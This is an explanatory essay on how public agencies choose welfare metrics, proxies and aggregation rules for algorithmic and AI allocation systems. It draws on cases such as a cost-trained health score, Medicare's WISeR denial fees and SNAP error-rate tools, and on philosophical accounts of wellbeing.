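# Choosing a welfare metric for AI systems that allocate public resources

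## What an allocation system does and where the welfare metric enters

An allocation system is software that scores, ranks or selects people or programmes for a limited public resource, such as hospital treatment, housing, home care or cash. Some systems are little more than a points table, while others use machine learning. Agencies have also begun to consider large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots, for the same work.

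A system that aims to put a resource where it does the most good needs a unit for measuring that good, called the welfare metric or currency. Health economists mostly use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life multiplied by a number for the quality of the person's health. Other candidates are points of life satisfaction, money, and capability, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. The choice of unit can change the conclusion about who should get a treatment, even when everyone agrees on the medical facts.

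### From candidates to a decision

An allocation begins with a set of candidates, who may be people or programmes, and a budget too small to serve them all. A model uses an agency's records to predict something about each candidate, such as the chance of becoming homeless or of dying within a year. A formula converts the prediction into a score, and a selection rule converts the scores into decisions. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agency ranks people by score and helps them in that order until the budget runs out.

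Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, reduce this to three ingredients: data on the population, a utility function u, and a capacity limit α, which is the share of people the programme can serve. The planner looks for the rule π that

maximises E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α.

Here x stands for what the agency knows about a person, y for the outcome it cares about, π(x) for the person's chance of getting help, and E for the average over the population. A large technical literature covers how to find the best π. The welfare metric enters through y and u, which the planner has to supply before the search for π can start.

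Selection rules differ too, so agencies using the same scores can help quite different people. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two such rules. Under hierarchical prioritisation, an agency ranks categories of people and serves each category in full before moving to the next; if the budget runs out partway through a category, everyone in it has an equal chance. Under weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the budget. Suppose 300 people want 100 places, with 60 people in the most urgent category, 80 in the middle one and 160 in the lowest. The hierarchical rule serves all 60, gives the middle group a one-in-two chance and gives the lowest group nothing. With the same predictions, weighted shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would give the three groups chances of roughly 83, 38 and 13 per cent.

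A decision does not guarantee an outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, treat prediction, decision and outcome as separate steps, and object that most deployed systems are tested for little besides predictive accuracy. In one trial they cite, software recommended the programme with the largest estimated effect for each job seeker, but caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

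### Four choices

People arguing about "what the algorithm optimises" tend to conflate the welfare metric, the proxy, the aggregation rule and the limits on the result, but an agency can change any one of these without changing the others.

The welfare metric defines what counts as a benefit and how much it counts. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) calls deciding how to represent and measure utility the "first value-laden choice" in a decision system. Some bodies settle this by rule. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, specifies the QALY in most cases as the measure of overall health gain. But as the philosopher Michael Lockwood pointed out in *Quality of Life and Resource Allocation* (1988), the QALY is in one sense only a framework, into which a user can plug any view of what makes a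 life worth living.

A proxy is a quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of the thing that is wanted. The usual proxy is baseline risk, which is how badly a person will do without help. Agencies like it because they can learn it from old records. But the benefit of help is the difference between a person's outcome with help, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), and a person can have a terrible Y(0) that no available help would change. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examines how closely risk tracks benefit in data from five randomised trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to gain more, but risk left much of the variation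 in gains unexplained. Choosing people by expected gain did substantially better than choosing them by risk, provided the estimates of gain were accurate. However, Sharma and Wilder simulated accurate estimates by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, and most of the trials lacked data rich enough to reach that accuracy otherwise. An agency that falls back on risk may have no better option, but it should know that it is not selecting people directly by how much they would benefit.

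The aggregation rule then turns many people's benefits into one ranking of allocations. The simplest rule is a sum, which *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses. In its model, each person has a welfare level between 0 and 1, aid raises it by a fixed amount up to the maximum of 1, and an allocation's value is the total of the gains. If aid is worth 0.2, lifting someone from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as much as lifting someone else from 0.7 to 0.9. A critic who thinks the first gain matters more objects to the sum rather than the metric, since both people gained 0.2.

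An agency can favour the badly off and still want to know whom it can help. People often defend risk scores by arguing that the worst off should come first, so the agency should predict who is worst off, but this confuses the proxy with the aggregation rule. When Sharma and Wilder repeated their comparison with rules that give extra weight to people at high risk, choosing by expected gain still generally did better than choosing by risk, provided the estimates were good.

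Limits are conditions that the result must meet regardless of the total. A city might reserve a fixed share of shelter places for Indigenous people, or forbid the use of some characteristic altogether. *A Justice-Based Framework* notes that a fairness requirement usually forces the decision-maker away from the rule that best serves the original goal. There is some disagreement about where fairness should enter. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues for keeping the prediction as accurate as possible and addressing justice in the rule that distributes the resource. That seems right, at least for clarity, because people can no longer use a prediction to know what to expect once it has been adjusted towards a fair result.

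These choices can affect how a budget is spent as well as the order of names on a list. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash-transfer programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. The planner could spend money on $100 transfers or on $13 surveys to find out who was poor. One version of the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible. The other gave more weight to gains for poorer households, so that $100 for a household living on $500 a year counted about seven times as much as $100 for one living on $1,000. Under the first goal, the best plan was to expand surveys and transfers together. Under the second, it was to spend much of the early budget on surveys. Only the utility function differed, and either goal could be described in a policy document as "helping the poor".

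### Why any ranking implies a view

An agency might hope to stay out of all this by adopting a sensible-looking formula and declining to say what it values. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, show why that does not work. They write the value of helping household i as

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼΔvᵢⱼ + a),

where Δvᵢⱼ is the effect of help on outcome j (health, say, or schooling), bⱼ is the value of that outcome, a is any value in being helped regardless of effect, and w(xᵢ) is the weight on households of that type. If a policy ranks one household above another, the first household's ΔS must be the larger, apart from error. So a ranking is a list of inequalities. Put someone who would gain one unit ahead of someone who would gain three, and, mistakes aside, the policy has weighted the first person's unit more than three times as heavily.

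Their case is PROGRESA, a cash programme that the Mexican government started in 1997. Officials built its poverty score by classing households as poor or not by income, then approximating that classification statistically from traits such as family structure and housing materials. The resulting ranking implies a trade-off between schooling and consumption, among others, though no step in the procedure weighed one against the other. The score placed indigenous households far above similar households, but indigenous households also gained much more from the money. Once Björkegren and colleagues allowed for that, the implied weight on them was slightly below everyone else's. They also found that a planner who cared only about schooling should have put richer households first, while one who cared only about consumption should have put indigenous households first. The same researchers complain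 in VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) that policy debates dwell on cut-offs and scoring formulas and leave questions about such priorities unspoken.

An allocation rule alone may not reveal the values behind it. A rule that puts the poor first could reflect a preference for the poor, equal concern for everyone combined with larger gains among the poor, or even a preference for the rich if the poor gain enough more. Separating these explanations requires good estimates of who benefits and an assumption that some traits affect how much a household benefits without affecting how much the policy favours it. Officials may also have been wrong about the policy's effects, so the rule may imply values that nobody held.

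In the 1980s, the philosopher John Harris proposed a lottery for patients competing for life-saving treatment. A lottery avoids ranking the entrants, but it still reflects a view about benefits, because it gives a patient who would gain one year of life the same claim as a patient who would gain twenty. Somebody also has to decide who may enter.

A newer method is to show an LLM two case files at a time, ask which person should come first, and combine the answers into a ranking. Nobody has to state a metric, but the ranking still implies one, which is harder to identify when it is unstated. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tried this on homeless households and emergency patients. They looked for circles, in which the model prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so that no single ranking fits all its answers. Their coefficient is ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number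 of circular threesomes and T_max is the maximum possible. (With four people, T_max is 2, so a single circle lowers ζ to 0.5.) They also checked whether repeated runs gave the same list. Of the three models they compared, Llama had the fewest circles and Qwen gave the most stable lists, so neither test can replace the other. Where circles occur, a person's place depends partly on how the software breaks them. As Pokharel and colleagues say, a model can also pass both tests while being consistently biased.

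### Whole groups and named people

Most welfare metrics were developed for choices between programmes, such as how much to spend on hip replacements and how much on kidney dialysis. Lockwood calls this macroallocation. He cites the economist Alan Williams, who in the 1980s estimated the cost of one QALY at about £750 through hip replacement, £5,000 through heart transplants and £14,000 through hospital dialysis. These figures describe an average patient and hide many differences between individuals. Lockwood notes, for example, that immobility bothers an athlete more than a philosopher. That may be tolerable when setting a national budget.

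Microallocation is the choice between named patients when there is not enough of a treatment for all of them. Lockwood noticed that the QALY's advocates preferred to talk about programmes, though their method also has clear implications for individuals. For example, it favours giving life-saving treatment to whoever would live longer afterwards.

Moving a metric from one level to the other causes problems in both directions. Heale (2016), in *Individualised and Personalised QALYs in Exceptional Treatment Decisions*, argues that population figures suit population policy but can fail an unusual patient. Suppose a drug costs £40,000 and gives the average patient one QALY, and the health service will pay up to £25,000 per QALY. The service refuses the drug to everyone, including a patient who would gain two QALYs at £20,000 each, which is under the limit. Heale proposes using the individual's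 own figures, both for the effect of treatment and for how the person values different states of health. But individual figures can also count against people, because the calculation that favours an exceptional responder also puts an identified person with a small expected gain at a disadvantage.

The cost of assessing people one at a time used to limit much of this, but machine learning has lowered it. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, trained a model to estimate how poor households in Bangladesh were from 1,578 statistics about their phone use. The model was less accurate than a survey of household assets and characteristics but more accurate than asking communities to rank their neighbours, and it was the most cost-effective method when the budget was small and there were many households to screen. They estimate that phone data would be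 the best method for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. *Street-Level AI* (2025) predicts rapid uptake of LLMs in allocation as well, and Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, reports on a pilot in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

Even when selecting individuals is cheap, it is not always a good choice. *Who Pays the RENT?* discusses a mathematical model in which selecting individuals works better than helping whole areas only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is large, though the paper also questions some of the model's assumptions. Still, agencies that could never have afforded to select individuals can now do so, and a metric built for comparing hospital departments may end up being used to compare two people in a waiting room.

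### Four people and two places

The sections that follow use one small example with invented figures. Four people want help, there are two places, and each place costs the same.

Ana will die now without treatment. Ben has the same illness and also a lifelong mobility disability. Carla lives with chronic pain, which treatment would ease. Dev has long been disabled, and his place would pay for personal help and equipment. Each arrow in the table runs from a person's life without the place to their life with it.

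| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life left | 0 → 10 | 0 → 10 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Health weight (1 = full health, 0 = as bad as being dead) | dead → 0.85 | dead → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | dead → 7.0 | dead → 7.0 | 4.5 → 6.0 | 7.0 → 7.2 |
| Capability score (0 to 1) | dead → 0.90 | dead → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.85 |

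The levels hold for every remaining year, and without discounting, a year far in the future counts as much as this one. The example also treats the figures as certain, which no real agency could do. With prediction and cost set aside, the choice among the six possible pairs depends on the welfare metric, the aggregation rule and any limits.

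## Find out what the existing system already optimises

Most agencies already have a scoring tool or a contractor that steers decisions towards certain outcomes, whether or not anyone has written those outcomes down. An audit should come before the choice of a new metric, partly because the metric will do little good if a contractor's fee still rewards different outcomes.

### How to run the audit

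Most of the work is reading documents, in this order:

1. Find the quantity that the developers trained the model to predict. It is usually a column in old records, such as dollars billed, and it may not match the name of the score.
2. Read the objective in the selection rule: whom it puts first, where it cuts off, and which total it tries to raise or lower.
3. Read the contract. Work out what the operator or vendor earns from a yes, a no and a delay.
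4. List the figures that bring a penalty, such as lost funding, and note which mistakes those figures leave out.
5. Compare all of this with the purpose in the statute or the programme's founding documents.

The last step is to look for a decision that would improve the measured figure while harming someone the programme exists to help. If such a decision is easy to find, the system has a problem. However, the audit can reveal only the incentive, and showing that anyone acted on it requires evidence about outcomes.

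### A health score that predicted spending

The best-known audit of this kind is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). American hospitals and insurers used a commercial score to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. At the hospital studied, the software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent.

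The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict each patient's costs. This choice was defensible because sick people cost more, insurers keep good records of spending, and the programmes were partly supposed to save money. But Black patients at the hospital cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would have revealed little wrong.

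Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The more often quoted figures, 17.7 and 46.5 per cent, come from a different exercise, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The first pair better indicates what an agency would get by changing the target.

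The score's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the maker's parent company, asking it to show that the score did not discriminate or to stop using it. The combined target still measured need and did not predict who would gain most from a nurse's help. Sharma and Wilder studied this gap between risk and benefit.

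### Medicare's fee for each denial

Medicare has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, doctors now need prior authorisation for 13 services if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. These include steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Technology companies review the requests using AI. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the agency runs the pilot under a legal power to test ways of reducing spending "while preserving or enhancing the quality of care".

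The companies' fee is in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*. For each denial of a request that stands, a company receives

fee = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is what Medicare typically spends on that service in the region. The discount d is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The multiplier q is 1 if the company's quality score is good, 0.95 if it is middling and 0.90 if it is the worst, but the company earns nothing for an approval, whatever its score.

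Suppose B is $1,000 and d is 10 per cent. A company then earns $225 for each denial that stands if it has a good quality score, and $202.50 if it has the worst. With a good score, it earns $22,500 from 100 justified denials. If it adds 12 wrongful ones that nobody overturns, it earns $22,680, even if they lower its score to the worst band. The quality multiplier alone is therefore a weak deterrent, although this calculation leaves out the cost of the extra reviews and the chance that CMS withholds payment or ends the contract.

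Much therefore depends on whether wrongful denials get overturned. A doctor can resubmit a request as often as necessary, and the company loses its fee if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days. A formal appeal is harder, because the doctor has to provide the treatment, submit the claim, have Medicare refuse it and then appeal. If the patient gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its fee.

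Another rule in the guide lets doctors become exempt from review if they submit at least ten requests and have 90 per cent approved. This saves careful doctors paperwork and saves the company the cost of checking them, but the company can earn nothing from an exempt doctor's requests.

CMS disputes that the scheme rewards refusing care. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that coverage rules have not changed, that a clinician must review every denial, and that the pilot excludes emergency care. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that companies bear the cost of all resubmissions and can be paid only once per patient for a given service, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. There is also waste to find. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* cites a government inspector's warning that Medicare's spending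 on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700 per cent in two years. However, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes much of the growth to higher prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect.

The programme's early record is poor. EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for its documents and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. Companies are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. According to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026), approval times at four University of Washington hospitals rose from 1–3 days to 15–20 days.

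The fee may not explain all of this. Companies earn nothing from delays, which look more like the result of a rushed launch. One company, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, although its fee encouraged the opposite. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies over problems such as backlogs, missing decision letters and, in Virtix's case, "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

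The best evidence on effects comes from a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Researchers compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, so the new requirement probably caused the drops. The effect on injections shrank from 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second. The researchers could not answer the most important question, which is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

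Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off* quotes CMS's plan to monitor patient outcomes, including hospitalisations and deaths. Those outcomes are much closer to welfare than a count of denials, but they do not affect the fee. CMS could have avoided the problem by paying for reviews regardless of the decision. Hanson reports that the contractors that normally process Medicare claims already receive the cost of their reviews on that basis.

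Congress had little say in the design. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a May 2026 ruling by Congress's audit office, found that the notice launching WISeR was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress. In July the Senate declined to take up a repeal, and the pilot continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

### Food assistance and the error rate

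The states that run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food, are under pressure from a new penalty for payment errors. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, but Blake explains in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would owe $50 million to $150 million. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, and 35 states could have to pay based on that year's figures.

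Several states have responded by buying or building AI tools that look for likely mistakes. Michigan's tool checks cases before a caseworker approves them. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that scores potential errors by risk so that staff can look at the riskiest cases first. West Virginia has bought the same software, and Florida has set aside $4 million for something similar.

The payment error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, so a state cannot improve it simply by paying everyone less. But as one commentator told Blake, the main rate leaves out people who qualify but whom the state wrongly turns away. A separate measure covers them. If a state approves a mother whose wages change every week, it may pay her slightly too much or too little, and the mistake counts towards the main rate. If it keeps asking her for payslips until she gives up, it pays her nothing and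 the main rate does not get worse. This could happen without any caseworker intending it, if a tool flags households with irregular incomes and the office is worried about its error rate.

It is unclear whether this is happening. Nevada says its software has not led to wrongful denials or delays, and officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that caseworkers make the decisions. Michigan reports that its tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 a case, but it has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly. That figure matters because an earlier Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of that system's fraud findings, it found that 93 per cent involved no fraud.

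The federal government could fix much of the incentive without touching the software, by attaching a penalty to wrongful denials as well.

### Australia's disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives disabled people individual budgets for support. According to NDIS (2026), a law that Parliament passed in August 2026 changes who can join the scheme, how it manages plans and how people may use their funding. Some parts are already in force and others will take effect over time.

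Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that the government plans to set funding using version 6 of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. An algorithm-based tool would use the assessment to determine a budget. As its name indicates, I-CAN measures how much support a person needs. In earlier versions, an interviewer rated how often someone needed help in different parts of life and how intensive that help had to be.

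A rating of needs is not yet a measure of welfare. To convert ratings into dollars, somebody has to decide what an hour of help with dressing is worth compared with an hour of help with going out. Most of the value judgement is in setting those prices, which still seem to be unsettled. Weisenberger, drawing on an anonymous tip and a researcher's submission to the Senate, reports that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool, and that it may legally count as a medical device needing a regulator's approval. The government calls it the gold standard. Outsiders can audit little beyond the questionnaire until the government publishes the conversion method and some test results.

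Meanwhile the scheme has begun changing budgets more directly. NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announces reductions in funding for social, economic and community participation and for improving daily living skills. The reductions do not affect help with eating, washing and dressing, or mobility equipment. People who need support around the clock can apply for a change to their plan if their budget is large enough, but participants cannot ask for a review of the reduction itself.

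This cut implies that personal help and equipment take priority over social participation. Dev, whose place in the running example pays for personal help and equipment, would keep both but could lose money for seeing friends or attending a class. Yet the scheme's founding Act of 2013 names independence and "social and economic participation" among its aims. The Act also requires officials to consider financial sustainability, so a cut somewhere may be defensible. But a needs assessment does not determine what people get if a separate decision can then reduce one part of everyone's support.

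### Are simple proxies good enough?

None of these four systems measures how much better a person's life would go with help, and no deployed system appears to rank individuals by QALYs or life satisfaction. The UK's liver-offering score probably comes closest, since it estimates the extra survival from a transplant, but it does not adjust for quality of life. Many other systems, such as South Africa's automated vetting of grant applicants, check whether people qualify and do not estimate benefit.

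Agencies have decent reasons to rely on costs, denials and payment errors. These are already in their records, so using them takes little extra work, and outsiders can check them. Predicting each applicant's QALY gain would require either a long questionnaire or a model's guess, which the applicant would struggle to contest.

The American health score is the most famous case against using a simple proxy, but it is also the best evidence for simple proxies. When researchers tested a count of chronic conditions in place of cost, the count was about as simple and directed help much better. Making the original score more complex would not have fixed it, because the developers had picked the wrong simple quantity.

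The argument that the proxy is cheap is weaker. A proxy can look inexpensive because its costs fall outside the budget of whoever chose it. Under WISeR, the government pays no fee when a company approves a request, but hospitals have hired staff to handle the paperwork, and KFF Health News reports that the government is paying for more appeals. Patients also lose time and suffer pain. One Oklahoma farmer told KFF Health News that he might travel to Kansas for his injections to avoid the approval process.

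Only part of WISeR can be audited. Its fee formula is public, so anyone can do the arithmetic above, but EFF says that even after the lawsuit, little is known about how the companies' models work or what data the companies trained them on. Even when a proxy is easy to inspect, it may be hard to check whether it matches the outcome it stands for. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health score only because they had patients' medical records alongside the scores. The *JAMA* researchers had a very large set of health records and still could not tell whether the lost care was needed.

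Simple proxies therefore seem worth keeping, provided the agency also measures what they leave out. The cheapest way is probably to have independent clinicians or caseworkers reassess a random sample of the people the system turned down, and to check how those people are doing some months later. The agency should then let the results affect the vendor's fee or the state's penalty, because a measure with no consequences will not offset one worth $225 a time.

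## Decide what is to count as welfare

An agency that gives up a proxy such as cost has to say what it will measure instead. The natural answer is how much better people's lives go, but philosophers disagree about what makes a life go better, and their theories lead to different measures. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) sorts these theories into three kinds. Some count only how a life feels, some count whether people get what they want, and the rest hold that some things are good for people regardless of what they want. Policy-makers also use a fourth standard, how people judge their own lives.

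### Four answers and their measures

If only experience counts, the agency should collect mood reports, in which people say how happy, anxious or pained they feel at the time. Experience clearly matters to some extent. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) describes a hypothetical man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain. The man lacks no ability in the usual sense, yet it would be strange to refuse him the medicine for that reason.

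But a measure of experience leaves things out. Suppose two people are equally happy with their friends, but one person's friends are sincere and the other's are only pretending. Scanlon thinks the second person has the worse life, though mood reports could not show the difference. Similarly, a care home that measured only mood could improve its results by falsely telling residents that their relatives had phoned.

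A preference theory can explain what is wrong here, because people want real friends and real phone calls. Its measures are based on what people would give up for a benefit, such as money (called willingness to pay) or years of life (as in many of the surveys behind QALYs). The main argument for this approach is that it avoids paternalism by treating each individual as the best or most legitimate judge of their own wellbeing (Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, 2024, *From Benefit-Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*).

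Counting every satisfied desire as welfare includes too much, because people want many things that have nothing to do with how their own lives go. In Scanlon's example, someone wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, and is no better off if it does. Counting only well-informed desires removes some of these cases but not all. A person who admires a stranger's struggle may want her to succeed, and may want it more after learning more about her, but her success does not improve the admirer's life. Scanlon also asks what an informed desire contributes. If he would want to learn French once he understood how it would change his life, those changes seem to be what makes it worth learning, and the desire adds little.

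Life-satisfaction surveys avoid some of this by asking people to rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Semple, in *Welfare-Consequentialism and Social Policy*, says many people like these surveys because respondents decide for themselves what matters, which leaves the state with the technical job of finding out what raises the scores. He credits this kind of reasoning with a successful case for more public spending on mental health therapy in the UK.

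People rating their life satisfaction cannot take into account what they do not know, and Semple's main example is how long they will live. Someone who answers 7 may have one year left or forty, so the scores alone would give no weight to saving lives. The WELLBY (one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year) deals with this by also counting years. Somebody then has to decide how low a score must be before an extra year stops being a benefit.

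The last answer is that some things are good for people even if they have learned to be content without them. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, describes a disabled man who has the same income and rights as other people and is just as happy, perhaps because of a jolly disposition or low aspirations. If he still has a claim to help with getting about, neither his happiness nor his income and rights can explain it. Sen's explanation is that he lacks a basic capability, the ability to move around. A capability questionnaire measures welfare in this sense.

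Somebody has to decide which capabilities to include and how much each one counts. Sen calls this a serious problem and expects the weights to depend on a society's conventions. Cohen objects that capability is too narrow, because food and heating also benefit people by nourishing them and keeping them comfortable, apart from anything they then become able to do. He thinks poor people in Britain should get help with winter electricity bills partly because being cold is unpleasant.

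### Should the state count welfare at all?

Even a correct theory of what is good for people might be the wrong guide for a public body. In the classic example, from Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975), a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He cares more about the monument than about food, but Scanlon denies that he has as strong a claim to strangers' help with building it as he would to their help with getting enough to eat. Food is more urgent, and urgency does not depend on how strongly someone wants a thing. An allocation system that ranked claims by strength of preference would put the monument first, and would also favour applicants who were good at describing how much they wanted something.

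Scanlon was not sure that he could justify this, and conceded in 1975 that the reasons for using objective standards seemed "inconclusive and possibly circular". He gave a better explanation in his 1996 lecture, which was that measures of people's shares for purposes of justice cover only the parts of life that social institutions are responsible for providing for. Two people could have the same capabilities while one was far happier and more successful. The measure might still be a good guide to what the state owes each of them, even if it would be a poor guide to which life a person should prefer.

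Sen's lecture gives another reason for caution about adding up welfare. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much benefit as someone else from any given income. If the two share $60,000 and benefit rises with the logarithm of income, total benefit is largest when the disabled person gets $20,000 and the other person gets $40,000. The disabled person is then worse off because of both the disability and the smaller share of income. Economists do use models with this feature. Ferranna and colleagues adopt one in which health multiplies the benefit of income, so an extra dollar benefits someone in poor health less, although their basic weights for correcting money figures depend only on income.

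Giving everyone the same resources does not necessarily make them equally well off. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging people's shares by goods such as income, rights and opportunities. Amartya Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, and that a disabled person gets nothing extra under this standard. He proposes looking at capability, meaning what people are able to do, but calls it only a partial guide. He says a planner could add it up across people or use it to put the worst off first.

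Cohen wants to count both abilities and feelings. He describes a man with paralysed legs and painful arms, and thinks that people who believe in equality would give him a wheelchair before asking how miserable he was. They would also give one to Dickens's Tiny Tim, though he is cheerful by nature. Cohen calls this broader measure "advantage". He would compensate people only for disadvantages that do not reflect their choices and that they would choose to be without. If one person knowingly cultivates an expensive interest and another acquires the same interest by accident, Cohen thinks the second has a stronger claim to compensation. Scanlon thinks it makes no difference how they acquired the interest.

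Cohen's test would be hard to use in an allocation system. An agency would have to judge how far someone's liver disease or debts resulted from free choices, and he admits that this may lead into the problem of free will. He replies that choices can be more or less genuine, depending for example on how much information people had. That is reasonable in philosophy, but an agency's records rarely show what people knew when they made a decision, and a model trained to guess would probably end up penalising people for being poor. The broader list of what matters seems more useful to an agency than the choice test.

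Counting feelings can also intrude on people's privacy. Cohen imagines an official from the Ministry of Equality at the door, asking, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" A system that ranks named applicants by how happy they are, or could become, raises this problem, which an anonymous survey comparing two programmes largely avoids.

On a narrower view, a health service should count only health. NICE comes close to this, since it usually relies on the QALY. One argument for this view follows from Scanlon's point about responsibility, since a health service exists to improve health and other bodies exist to provide housing or company. Another is that a hospital counting all welfare would have reason to save a happily married patient ahead of a lonely one, because each year saved would contain more welfare, and most people would find that repugnant.

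However, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, point to a growing view that health alone is often insufficient, particularly when a programme combines health with social care or affects patients' families. For example, Dev's place raises his health weight by only 0.10 but his capability score by 0.50, because personal help and equipment let him do much more without making him much healthier. Counting only health is defensible if another department has its own budget for people like Dev, but if he and Ana compete for the same money, counting only health ignores most of what he would gain.

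### Money

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get a benefit. Economists apply it to the risk of death through the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,410 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. The reduction would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is the total they would pay, $14.1 million. This figure measures what people would pay for many small reductions in risk, not what an identified person would pay to avoid certain death.

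That is also the central figure that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses in 2026 to analyse regulations. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. To value a year of life, HHS divides the central figure by a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy, with future years discounted. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that is 23.1 years, so a year is worth $611,000. A QALY is worth more, $726,000, because people do not spend all their remaining years in full health, so the same total is divided by only 19.5 QALYs.

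The discount rate makes a large difference. At 7 per cent, a year of life is worth $1,030,000 and a QALY $1,205,000. A higher rate raises the value of a present year because HHS spreads the same $14.1 million over fewer discounted years.

Converting everyone's QALYs to dollars at $726,000 each does not change who comes first in a queue for treatment. Money is more useful for comparing unlike things. For example, HHS values an hour of unpaid time, including time spent on benefit applications, at $20.27. If an agency adds questions that take 100,000 applicants an hour each, it imposes a cost of about $2 million, which it can compare with the gain from choosing people more accurately.

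The best-known fault of willingness to pay is that it depends on ability to pay. Suppose willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, as HHS assumes when projecting its figures into future years, and the median income is $50,000. An agency can protect either 10,000 people in a rich area or 30,000 in a poor one, reducing each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000.

| | Rich area | Poor area |
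|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Deaths prevented | 1 | 3 |
| Willingness to pay per person | $2,820 | $705 |
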